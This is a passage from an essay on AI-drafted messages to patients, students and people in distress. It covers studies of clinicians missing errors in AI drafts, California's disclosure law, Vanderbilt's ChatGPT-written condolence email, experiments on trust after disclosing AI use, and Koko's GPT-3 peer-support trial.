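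The low adoption is reassuring in one respect, because it shows that clinicians were not accepting every draft. Adoption may rise, however, since better drafts are already available. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts would need much less editing. The researchers measured neither editing time nor patient outcomes, and they say the study does not establish that the drafts are clinically safe. If hospitals adopt drafts like these, clinicians will probably use more of them and see fewer obvious faults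 that would keep them alert.

### The draft's answer and the doctor's

A study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston shows how a draft can change what a doctor tells a patient. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to create 100 imaginary cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom. An oncologist corrected the cases for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's draft answers until they would be willing to send them. Each doctor handled 26 cases, which gave 156 assessments of the drafts.

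Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organisation, reports that the doctors found 58% of the drafts acceptable without editing, and that 7% would have been unsafe if left unedited. The 7% comes from 11 of the 156 assessments, in which the doctor saw a risk of severe harm. In one assessment the doctor saw a risk of death. Most of the dangerous drafts had the medical facts right but misjudged how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it.

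The doctors' own answers averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than to the doctors' own answers. GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the doctors' answers to tell the patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next, and more likely to offer general education and self-care advice. So a doctor who would have written two lines asking the patient to come in might instead have sent several paragraphs on managing the symptom at home.

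Doctors who answered the same question also agreed with each other more after seeing a draft. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Patients may benefit if the advice they get depends less on which doctor answers. But agreement between two doctors is usually reassuring because they reached it separately, and here both had started from the same text. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own, which would mean they were consenting to a message rather than forming one.

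### How far the drafts are from what doctors would write

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a clinician would have to change a draft to turn it into the reply she would have written herself. The Dartmouth College team collected 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and their clinicians at a large rural health system. They trained models on about 144,000 of these and drew their test sets from the remaining 2,000.

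The team compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. *Precision* is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and *recall* is the share of her own reply that the draft already contains. The score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score of 1 would mean that the clinician had nothing to change. The team treats a score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing, assuming that adding a sentence takes the same effort as deleting one. Another language model did the matching, so the estimate isn't based on observing clinicians edit drafts.

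The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, scored 0.26 on a set of 100 partly synthetic messages. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so a clinician who wanted her own reply would have had to delete about four-fifths of the draft and write more than half of the answer herself. When the team used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24, so Gemini's draft was about as useful as one from a colleague who didn't know how that doctor would answer.

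The models also erred consistently in the same direction. The table compares clinicians' replies with drafts from three small models with no special training or instructions.

| The reply contains | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |

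Clinicians often ask patients a question before answering them, but the models hardly ever did. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

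A reviewer could easily have approved the advice about diet, because nothing in it was wrong. The fault was that the reply left out a question, just as the letter to Robert's widow left out the nurse. Extra training helped the models a good deal with such questions, so this weakness may be temporary. Seegmiller and colleagues also suggest that, instead of drafting a reply, the software could give the clinician a theme, such as asking about symptoms, and leave the content to her.

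Dartmouth's article says that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing their own replies, but the study doesn't show this, because it didn't measure anyone's time and the health system wasn't using the models for live messages. The results from Boston also suggest that clinicians won't make all the changes that Seegmiller and colleagues counted. A doctor who sees a decent draft may accept it, even though she would have written something quite different. The reply then takes less effort than the score implies, but the patient doesn't get the answer, or the question, that the doctor would have written alone.

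### Four faulty drafts

The most direct test of whether doctors catch errors is a simulation that Joshua Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it.

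Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days if untreated.

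For each of the four faulty drafts, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the error, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Only five dealt with the child's ketoacidosis. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the faulty drafts unchanged.

At least 13 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, but at most nine sent that draft unedited. So at least four physicians edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted those physicians as careful reviewers.

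Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they were trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues think the good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant about the bad ones. A later section, *Checking a finished draft compared with writing with help*, covers why reviewers miss errors.

The sample was small, and the twenty physicians knew that no real patient was waiting. In a clinic they might have read more carefully, or less carefully at the end of a long day. They all worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have made the same mistakes on their own. A physician who hadn't heard that the vaccination guidance had changed would probably have given the old advice anyway. Lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the mistake about the child, since most primary care physicians know the signs of ketoacidosis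 and might well have thought of it if they had not read about stomach viruses first.

### What the errors could add up to

Suppose a hospital's AI system writes 1,000 drafts and 70 of them are unsafe, the 7% rate found in the Boston study. If clinicians miss 65% to 75% of the unsafe drafts, as the physicians did in Biro's simulation, between 46 and 53 unsafe replies reach patients. On these figures review is worth having, but it stops only about a quarter to a third of the unsafe drafts.

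This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the two percentages describe different things. The 7% comes from oncologists judging answers to imaginary cancer patients, while the 65% to 75% comes from family doctors facing four errors in primary care, one of which was a spelling mistake. The 7% also includes only drafts in which the oncologists noticed a danger, so it makes little sense to assume that doctors would miss the danger in two-thirds of them. It leaves out any dangers the oncologists missed, so the true share of unsafe drafts could be higher.

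The 7% is also imprecise. It comes from 11 cases in 156, so by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%. Clinicians also don't use every draft. At Stanford's rate of 20%, they would use 200 of the 1,000 drafts. If they chose at random, 14 of those would be unsafe and 9 to 11 would get through, but they probably reject bad drafts more often than good ones.

Still, the calculation shows that a hospital needs to measure how many faults its own clinicians catch in its own drafts. It also shows that a better model can matter more than a reviewer, which is where a defence of autonomous sending in medicine should start. If a newer model wrote only 20 unsafe drafts in 1,000, a hospital that sent all its drafts unread would expose patients to fewer unsafe replies than one that reviewed the older model's drafts.

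However, a hospital with the newer model could have doctors review its drafts too. If they missed 70% of the 20 unsafe drafts, they would stop six. They might relax as the drafts improved, and if they came to miss 90%, they would stop only two. The patients who got a safe reply as a result would presumably think it worth a few minutes of a doctor's time, but a hospital might reasonably ask whether those minutes would help more people elsewhere.

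### What patients want to know

Patients tend to like the AI's replies. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* found that members of the public were more satisfied with AI answers to patients' questions than with clinicians'. It suggests that extreme brevity lowered satisfaction with the clinicians' answers.

The most useful study of disclosure is from Duke University's health system. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 members of the system's patient advisory committee in late 2023. Each participant read up to three exchanges, about a refill request, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. A physician had written some of the replies and GPT-3.5 the others. The researchers then told participants that a human had written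 the reply, told them that AI had, or didn't say who had written it. Some of these labels were false, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher for the AI's text than for the physicians' text, and rated how cared for they felt 0.43 points higher. A label naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a label naming a human, and by 0.09 compared with no label. The label's effect did not detectably vary with the seriousness of the question. Subtracting the label's 0.13-point effect from the AI text's 0.30-point advantage suggests that an honestly labelled AI reply would still have scored about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than an honestly labelled human one.

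So a hospital that hides the AI's part in its replies makes patients only slightly more satisfied. But the participants were volunteers reading about hypothetical patients, and someone waiting for her own scan results might care more about who wrote to her. Physicians had also checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so the result doesn't support sending unchecked ones.

Leaving replies unlabelled may also mislead people. Participants reacted the same way to an unlabelled reply as to one labelled as written by a human, and Cavalier and colleagues infer that patients may assume a human wrote a reply unless told otherwise. They argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, regardless of how disclosure affects satisfaction scores.

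When the researchers offered patients five versions of the notice, the most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That wording describes a doctor writing the reply with AI help, an arrangement that most hospitals in these studies were not using. It would mislead patients if the doctor had only glanced at a finished draft and pressed "send".

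The Colorado clinics used a more accurate notice, "Automatically generated and then edited by", followed by the name of the clinician or staff member, though this is still wrong when that person made no edits.

One of the Colorado drafts shows why a patient might care. A patient asked for an address to send the doctor a holiday gift basket. The AI drafted a polite refusal in the doctor's name, saying that professional boundaries ruled out personal gifts. English and colleagues point out that the American Medical Association's code of ethics does allow gifts in limited circumstances. The question was small and didn't affect anyone's health, but it was between two people who knew each other, and the patient would have taken the refusal as the doctor's own decision.

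### California's exemption

California law requires disclosure, with a large exception. California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. Since 1 January 2025, these messages have had to include a notice that AI generated them and instructions for contacting a human, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*. The notice must appear prominently at the beginning of an email and stay visible throughout an online chat, according to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024). The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed the duty as existing law in August.

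California's disclaimer law does not apply if the message has been "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified healthcare provider" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI*, 2024). It also does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

There are good reasons for the exception. If every message that AI helped write needed the same notice, a patient couldn't tell a reply that her doctor had rewritten from one that nobody had read. The exception also gives clinics a reason to have someone review their messages, since the Duke survey suggests that patients like a reply slightly less when told that AI wrote it. Finally, the exception leaves a licensed person responsible for what the message says.

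The exception assumes that a doctor's review will catch serious errors, but in Biro's simulation 15 of the 20 physicians missed the signs of ketoacidosis in a child. All 20 were the kind of reviewer the exception covers, and they had been asked to review the drafts. Had they been writing to real patients in California, those 15 could have sent their replies to the child's family without any notice that AI had drafted them. The family would have received advice about a stomach virus, apparently from their own doctor, with no instructions for reaching a person if they had doubts. A doctor who clicked "send" without reading the draft would not qualify for the exception, but the hospital's records might look much the same.

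California's exception treats review as a substitute for disclosure, but they protect patients in different ways. Review may remove an error before the patient sees it. If an error gets through, disclosure gives her a reason to question it, and the contact instructions give her a way to do so. She still needs that protection when doctors miss two-thirds of faulty drafts. California could keep the exception for the AI notice but require the contact instructions on every AI-drafted clinical message, which would add one line of text to each message. The Colorado clinics went further and disclosed the AI's part even though a member of staff had edited the reply.

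### Replies that nobody reads first

AB 3030 doesn't stop a clinic from sending clinical replies that no one has reviewed, as long as they carry the notice and the instructions. Tim Burdick, a family physician and one of the Dartmouth researchers, says he does not foresee a time when the portal could reply to patients without a clinician editing the message first. His team is working on PortalPal, a system that would automate some of the steps in getting more information from patients. This is a more modest use of automation, and it might supply the questions that the models in the Dartmouth study rarely included.

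A clinic under pressure might prefer a form of sampled supervision, in which the software answers routine messages alone and passes serious ones to a doctor. This would work well for requests to move an appointment. For clinical questions, it depends on whether the software can tell which messages are serious, and the most dangerous drafts in these studies got this wrong. In Boston, most of the harmful drafts misjudged urgency. In Biro's simulation, the AI treated a child's ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Software that sorted messages the same way would have classed that message as routine, and no doctor would have seen it.

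## A university's condolence email written with ChatGPT

The doctors who reviewed AI drafts were looking for mistakes, but a message with very few mistakes can still offend the people who receive it, as staff at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee found in February 2023. A gunman had just killed three students and injured five others at Michigan State University. The Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Peabody College, Vanderbilt's school of education, emailed the college about the shooting. CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting* reports that the text was labelled a "paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model" in small type near the signatures.

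### Who wrote it, who approved it and what the apology conceded

Associate dean Nicole Joseph, assistant dean Hasina Mohyuddin and graduate assistant Chenxi Zhu signed the email. The student newspaper did not report which of them prompted ChatGPT or how much of its text they changed. The word "paraphrase" suggests that somebody reworded the text, perhaps lightly. ChatGPT could not send email at the time, so a person must have decided the message was ready.

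Most of the email was about building a safe and inclusive environment. According to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023), the email mentioned Peabody once and nothing else specific to Vanderbilt, and it referred to "recent Michigan shootings" when there had been only one. The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* adds that the email didn't tell students where to get support.

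Joseph apologised the next day for how her office had produced the email. She called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment" and said that using it "in a time of sorrow" contradicted the college's values. But she stood by the email's message of inclusivity, which she said her office believed in.

The dean of the college, Camilla Benbow, also apologised. In The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI deans to temporarily step back following ChatGPT-crafted message* (2023), she says the email "missed the crucial need for personal connection and empathy". The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI deans Nicole Joseph, Hasina Mohyuddin reinstated after utilizing ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Joseph and Mohyuddin stepped back from their posts and returned on 11 April.

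Benbow also said that the email had skipped the college's normal "multiple layers of review" and that she hadn't seen it before it went out. At least one member of staff had approved the text, however. The students complained about the lack of personal effort rather than the lack of review. Samuel Lu, a second-year student, told The Vanderbilt Hustler that he couldn't take the message seriously because nobody had made the effort to express "genuine thoughts and feelings" in it. Bethanie Stauffer, a recent graduate, objected that the staff couldn't be bothered to reflect on community themselves.

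Another reviewer would probably have corrected "shootings" and added a number for the counselling service. A reviewer worried about embarrassment might also have deleted the line about ChatGPT, which would have improved the writing but made the email less honest. To address Lu's complaint, the reviewer would have had to ask the office to think about what it wanted to say, or whether it should write at all.

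### The sincerity argument

Lu's complaint applies to a whole class of messages. The philosopher John Searle called thanks, apologies and condolences *expressives*, because their point is to express how the speaker feels about something. The argument against letting a machine compose them runs as follows:

1. A condolence, an apology or a thank-you reports the sender's attitude to the recipient or to what has happened to her.
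2. Its worth to her depends partly on the attention that the sender gave it. That attention is evidence of the attitude, and it is also part of what the sender is giving her.
3. A sender who approves a machine's text has usually given it much less attention than one who worked out what to say.
4. So the message is usually worth less to her, even if nothing in it is wrong.

The two reasons in the second premise have different consequences when the sender hides the AI's role. If attention matters only as evidence, a recipient who never finds out has a false belief but gets the same comfort. If attention is part of the gift, she has received less than she thinks, whether or not she finds out.

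The third premise is the easiest to attack. Someone can spend half an hour choosing a sympathy card with a verse by a stranger, and few widows would mind. Someone else can spend an hour with a chatbot, rejecting drafts until one expresses what they mean. A person can also type "so sorry for your loss" by hand with their mind elsewhere. The argument is therefore about attention, and a machine matters because it makes attention easier to fake. Four thoughtful paragraphs used to be decent evidence that somebody had thought about what to write, but now a chatbot can produce them in ten seconds.

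Another objection is that institutions rarely put much attention into these messages anyway. The blog post *About that Vanderbilt post-shooting email* calls post-shooting sympathy notes "often generic and soulless" and asks whether using AI matters if the sender has nothing human to say. Jackson Davis, a Peabody student, more harshly called the email a "mask-off moment" and complained that university administrations habitually put out empty statements. If he is right, the email lost little by being written with ChatGPT, because staff would have put little attention into writing it themselves.

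This is a fair objection to blaming the software alone, but it does little to defend the email. Vanderbilt's dean of students, G. L. Black, had already written to students about the shooting two days earlier. The Peabody office could have said nothing, or tried to find out which students had family or friends at Michigan State. Laith Kayat, a Vanderbilt senior from Michigan whose younger sister was at Michigan State, called the use of ChatGPT "disgusting".

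The sincerity argument is weaker for messages that do more than express a feeling. A passenger whose airline has lost her suitcase wants the airline to admit fault and refund her, and she may not care who wrote the apology. The condolence email came from an office several hundred miles from the shooting, and its senders had almost nothing to offer except their concern.

### Ghostwriters and proxies

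Leaders have long signed words that others wrote, and most people accept this. The sincerity argument would be too broad if it meant that every speech by a president with a speechwriter was wrong.

The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles that people usually treat as one. The *animator* utters the words, the *author* chooses them, and the *principal* is the person whose position they express. A president reading a speech is its animator and principal, while the speechwriter is its author. This arrangement is acceptable when the audience knows the custom and cares more about the president's position than her writing ability, and when she has read the words and adopted them as her own. A statement on a treaty easily meets these conditions, but a student's essay does not, because its purpose is to show what the student can think and write. Joseph Sexton, another Peabody student,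 pointed out the irony that people presume students who use ChatGPT for coursework are cheating.

Ghostwritten love letters fail for a related reason. Stanford HAI compares AI writing tools to Cyrano de Bergerac, who in Edmond Rostand's play writes to Roxane on behalf of a man who can barely put a sentence together. Roxane judges that man by the letters, which actually show what Cyrano is like.

People objected to the use of machines in condolence letters long before ChatGPT. In December 2004 the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, acknowledged that he had not personally signed more than 1,000 letters to the families of service members who had died in military action. A machine had signed them. He said that he had written and approved the letters, and he promised to sign each one himself in future. Signing them by hand would not have changed the words, but it would have given each family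 a few seconds in which he had their relative's name in front of him.

Speaking openly through a proxy avoids some of this trouble. An ambassador who says "the president sends her condolences" doesn't pretend that the president chose the words. A lawyer can pass on a client's apology and commit him to paying compensation. But neither can be sorry on someone else's behalf, so the recipient still has to believe that the president or the client meant it. A chatbot can act as a proxy in the same way, provided that somebody already felt the sympathy or regret and asked for the message because of it.

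It is less clear whether people mind a machine ghostwriter more than a human one. Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei gave 208 people hypothetical scenarios about efforts to keep up a close relationship. Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) reports no significant difference between help from another person and help from AI in how much effort people thought their partner had made, how satisfied and certain they felt about the relationship, or how appropriate they found the help. The study was small enough to miss a modest difference, but it suggests that people mostly object to a friend outsourcing the effort at all. The same three researchers argue in *What if I Use Help for This?* that keeping up a relationship takes sincere effort from both sides, and that outside help of either kind may reduce that effort.

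Evidence from the workplace points the other way. Glessmer (2025) reports that in experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, a professor lost more trust by using AI for grading than by using a human assistant. Students have long been used to assistants marking their work, which may explain part of the difference.

Institutional condolences give another reason to distinguish speechwriters from chatbots. When a speechwriter drafts a university's letter about a shooting, the president may only skim it, but the speechwriter has had to think about the students who died and the people reading. The university can truthfully say that somebody there thought about them. If an employee types one line into ChatGPT and approves the result, perhaps nobody has. A good speechwriter might also tell the president that the office has nothing to add, whereas a chatbot told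 to write a condolence will normally write one.

### Experiments on effort and trust

The largest body of evidence on the effects of disclosure is Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Its thirteen experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, covered supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds. People who disclosed that they had used AI were consistently trusted less than people who did not disclose it. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell by between 16% and 20% in three of the experiments. Trust fell even with milder wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output.

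A follow-up study, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), used a message closer to Vanderbilt's. The researchers asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half then saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other half saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a gap of just under half a standard deviation.

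Participants who knew the director had used ChatGPT also thought his way of working was less typical and saw him as less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that people notice something unusual, then doubt the person's effort and sincerity, and so trust the person less. Their data fit that sequence but cannot establish it, because the researchers measured these impressions without varying each one separately. They also warn that their participants were judging strangers, and that trust may work differently in established relationships.

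How long the penalty lasts will depend on why people object to AI-written letters. If they object mainly because the letters are unusual, they will stop as the letters become common. If they object because the sender made little effort, familiarity won't help much, at least for condolences and thanks. The surveys of American donors give some support to the second explanation, since donors' reluctance to give to charities that use AI barely changed as they grew more familiar with AI. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* leaves the question open.

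Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman studied degrees of AI assistance in a 2025 survey of 1,100 full-time professionals in the United States. HR Dive reports that more than eight in ten considered a supervisor sincere when AI had helped only lightly with a message, but only 40% to 52% did when it had helped heavily. Employees accepted AI for routine information such as meeting reminders but were more critical when a message needed a personal touch. The same readers found AI-assisted writing professional, and in the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, Coman describes a tension between how people see the message and how they see its sender. Patients in the Duke survey were similarly split, preferring the AI's text but liking it slightly less once they knew that AI had written it.

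A newer experiment partly contradicts the finding that any disclosed AI help reduces trust. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed each of 547 participants either a work email or a social media post in favour of remote working, sent by someone called JT. They told participants that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to help "refine and present their thoughts", or that AI had written it without JT's help or oversight. Participants rated how trustworthy JT seemed from 1 to 7.

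| Who wrote it | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

For the work email, the difference between JT alone and JT with help was small enough to be due to chance. Participants trusted JT much less only when AI had written the whole email. This differs from the Arizona results, perhaps because participants were told that the thoughts were JT's own. The middle row is therefore close to human-at-your-side drafting, and the bottom row is close to autonomous sending. No participant saw an email that AI had written and JT had then read and approved, which may be what happened at Vanderbilt.

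An opinion about remote working is also very different from a condolence. Sahebi and colleagues cite a more comparable study by Glikson and Asscher, which found that when senders used AI tools to write apology emails, people thought the apologies less authentic and were less willing to forgive. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* reports that AI saves time in personal communication but may damage the sender's reputation.

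### The cost of telling and the risk of hiding

Vanderbilt's critics knew about ChatGPT because the office had disclosed its use in small type in the email. Without that line, readers might have taken the email for one more bland official statement. Another institution could easily conclude that the office's mistake was disclosing that it had used ChatGPT.

The experiments give some support to that cynical conclusion, but they also show a risk in following it. Schilke says that trust falls furthest when somebody else reveals that a person used AI. Suppose that disclosing costs an organisation an amount of trust *d*, that exposure by somebody else costs a larger amount *e*, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. Hiding the AI then costs *p* × *e* on average, which is less than the cost of disclosing whenever

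*p* < *d* ÷ *e*

If exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, an organisation that cares only about trust does better by hiding its use of AI unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. For a single email, the chance is seldom that high. The Vanderbilt Hustler ran the Peabody email through a detector that OpenAI had just released, and it rated the text as likely AI-generated. But OpenAI said that the tool gave this rating to only 26% of AI-generated text. If such detectors had been the only way to be exposed, disclosure would have been the better choice only if exposure lost nearly four times as much trust.

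The more messages an organisation writes with undisclosed AI help, the more likely it is to be found out. If each message has a 2% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of 35 is exposed is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. One discovery also leads people to doubt the organisation's other messages. After the Peabody email, the newspaper tested Black's earlier email and Joseph's apology with the same detector, and Sexton asked whether the university would use ChatGPT for the death of a student or a member of staff. A spokesperson had to say that the university did not use AI to generate its messages. If people reacted like this to an office that had been open about using ChatGPT, they would probably be more suspicious of one that had hidden it.

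Self-interest therefore doesn't settle in general whether senders should disclose that they used AI, and the better reason to disclose is moral. Somebody who reads a condolence takes it as a sign that the sender thought about her. If he knows he barely did and doesn't tell her, he benefits from a belief he knows is false. He must disclose the AI's role when it has removed something the recipient would assume was there. He doesn't have to disclose every use of software, such as a spellchecker, because nobody takes correct spelling as proof that the writer can spell.

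Participants in the remote-working study rated the importance of disclosure at 5.40 out of 7. They expected a disclosure to have little effect on their view of a text, giving an average answer of 4.17, where 4 meant no effect. Yet the people who learned that JT had used AI for a social media post trusted JT less. Readers seem to want disclosure without expecting it to lower their trust, so a sender who relies on what they say will lose more trust than expected.

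The University of Arizona describes three policies an organisation could adopt. It could let individuals decide whether to disclose their use of AI, make disclosure compulsory and enforce it, or build a culture in which people regard AI use as normal. Schilke and Reimann add that a compulsory rule without enforcement penalises only those who obey it. Some laws now require disclosure even when it harms the sender (see *AI agents that write to customers and strangers with nobody checking*). Making AI use seem normal may work for meeting reminders, but for condolences it would work only by teaching people to expect less thought from those who write to them. An organisation can avoid the dilemma more simply by having a person decide what to say.

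### The postscript test

Kenna Barrett, a fundraiser who also teaches fundraising, suggests a rule of thumb in *ChatGPT Poses Ethical Quandaries for Nonprofits* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). She says people should write an email themselves if they can't imagine adding the postscript "This email was written by generative A.I." She cites Vanderbilt as an institution that learned this from a bad experience.

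The rule takes a few seconds to apply and makes the sender look at the message from the recipient's side before it goes out. It also sorts cases roughly correctly, since few people would mind the postscript on a parking notice but most would mind it on a letter to a widow.

Vanderbilt is an awkward example, however, because the Peabody office passed Barrett's test as worded. The staff could imagine adding the note, and did add it, but they misjudged how students would take it. Kayat could quickly have told them. A sender who is busy or far from the event will struggle to predict that reaction, so the rule works better if she shows the message and the note to someone who resembles the recipient.

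The rule also forbids too much if applied strictly. Disclosure lowered trust in all sorts of work in the Arizona experiments, so a sender who wanted to avoid any loss of trust would have to give up AI for nearly everything. A man with dyslexia, for example, might want to thank the nurse who cared for his wife. He knows exactly what he wants to say, but he uses a chatbot because his spelling embarrasses him. He might well dread adding "written by generative A.I.", but the letter is his, and telling him to write it alone could mean the nurse never hears from him.

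The dyslexic man's main problem with the postscript is that it would be untrue. A better test would use an accurate note. He could write something like "I decided what to say, and software helped me with the wording", and the nurse would probably still be touched. Peabody would have written "We asked ChatGPT for a message about the shooting and changed some of it", if that is what happened. The fundraiser who typed rough lines about Robert's nurse could honestly send the widow a note like the dyslexic man's, but a colleague who had only approved a finished draft could not.

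Even this version tests only whether a message is sincere. A clinic could honestly label a reply about a child's vomiting as AI-written, and the parents might not mind, but the advice could still be dangerous. Messages that pass the test therefore still need fact-checking.

Barrett's advice to write the email yourself depends on somebody having the time. A charity with three staff and 200 bereaved donors a month may not have time to write four paragraphs to each, but a condolence can be much shorter. Very short replies may have lowered people's satisfaction with clinicians' answers to medical questions, but there the patient needed information. A fundraiser who remembers a widow's call can type "I was so sorry to hear about Robert, and I've told the ward what you said about the nurse" faster than she can review a page of ChatGPT's writing, and that sentence contains two facts that no template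 does.

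## AI-written messages in therapy and emotional support

People who write to a therapist or a support line may be too distressed to judge the reply well. The best-known attempt to answer them with AI took place at Koko, a San Francisco nonprofit that connects people in distress with volunteers through messaging apps.

### Koko's experiment with GPT-3

Koko offers *peer support*, meaning help from other users rather than clinicians. CCStartup describes how this works on the chat platform Discord. Someone who wants help answers a bot's multiple-choice questions, including one about her darkest thought about her problem. The bot passes a few sentences about the problem to another user, who can send back a short reply. Both users stay anonymous.

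In October 2022, Koko let volunteer helpers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT, to draft replies. Gizmodo reports that they could edit, send or reject each draft. This was human-in-the-loop review, but the volunteers knew only a few sentences about the recipient.

Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, described the experiment on Twitter on 6 January 2023. According to Upcarta's *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, a copy of his thread, it covered about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated replies composed by AI under human supervision significantly higher than replies people wrote alone. Response times fell by half, to under a minute. In that time a helper had to read about a stranger's trouble, read the draft and decide whether to send it, which made a bad reply hard to catch.

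Koko nevertheless withdrew the feature. According to Lethbridge (2023) in *Stephen*, Morris said this was because the replies stopped working when people found out that a machine had helped write them. Morris called simulated empathy "weird" and "empty".

### What Koko measured and what Morris inferred

The ratings and response times were measured, but Morris's explanation for the withdrawal was an inference, and it doesn't fit well with his account of what recipients knew. He told Gizmodo Australia that Koko explained the AI's role when people joined, and that replies written with its help carried a note saying "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". If recipients read and understood that note, they knew about the AI's role when they gave those replies higher ratings, which would be evidence that disclosed AI help can work.

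Users may not have understood the note. Kowatek's *ChatGPT used by mental health tech app in AI experiment with users*, a reposted news report, says the note didn't explain what Koko Bot was. Users on Discord had just answered questions from a Koko bot, so they could easily have thought the name referred to the software that delivered the message. If so, the ratings mostly reflect replies that people believed a human had written.

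None of the reported figures compares ratings before and after recipients learned about the AI. Lethbridge also reports that Morris later clarified that the participants were himself and his team. They can't have been the 4,000 people who received messages, so he presumably meant that the "people" who found the replies empty were Koko's own staff. Their impression has some value because they knew the service well, but it is not a finding about people in distress.

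The comparison behind the higher ratings was also not randomised, because helpers chose when to use a draft and could reject bad ones. Morris gave a *p*-value below 0.001, which means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but the *p*-value doesn't measure how large the difference was. The ratings also don't show whether people felt better the next day, only whether they liked the message.

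Most of the public anger was about consent. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports Morris's defence that users had known and agreed, and that he hadn't needed their consent anyway because they had accepted the standard user agreement. It also quotes the medical ethicist Art Caplan, who said that anyone who wanted to set back AI in mental health should "start exactly this way".

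Koko's helpers could send a reply without writing any of it, but Koko could instead have given them a tool that offered suggestions as they wrote. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial of such an AI tool, used by people replying to someone in need of support. Their replies became more empathic than those of a control group, especially among people who had struggled to express empathy, and the researchers saw no sign that participants relied on the tool too much.

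### Experiments on machine-written empathy

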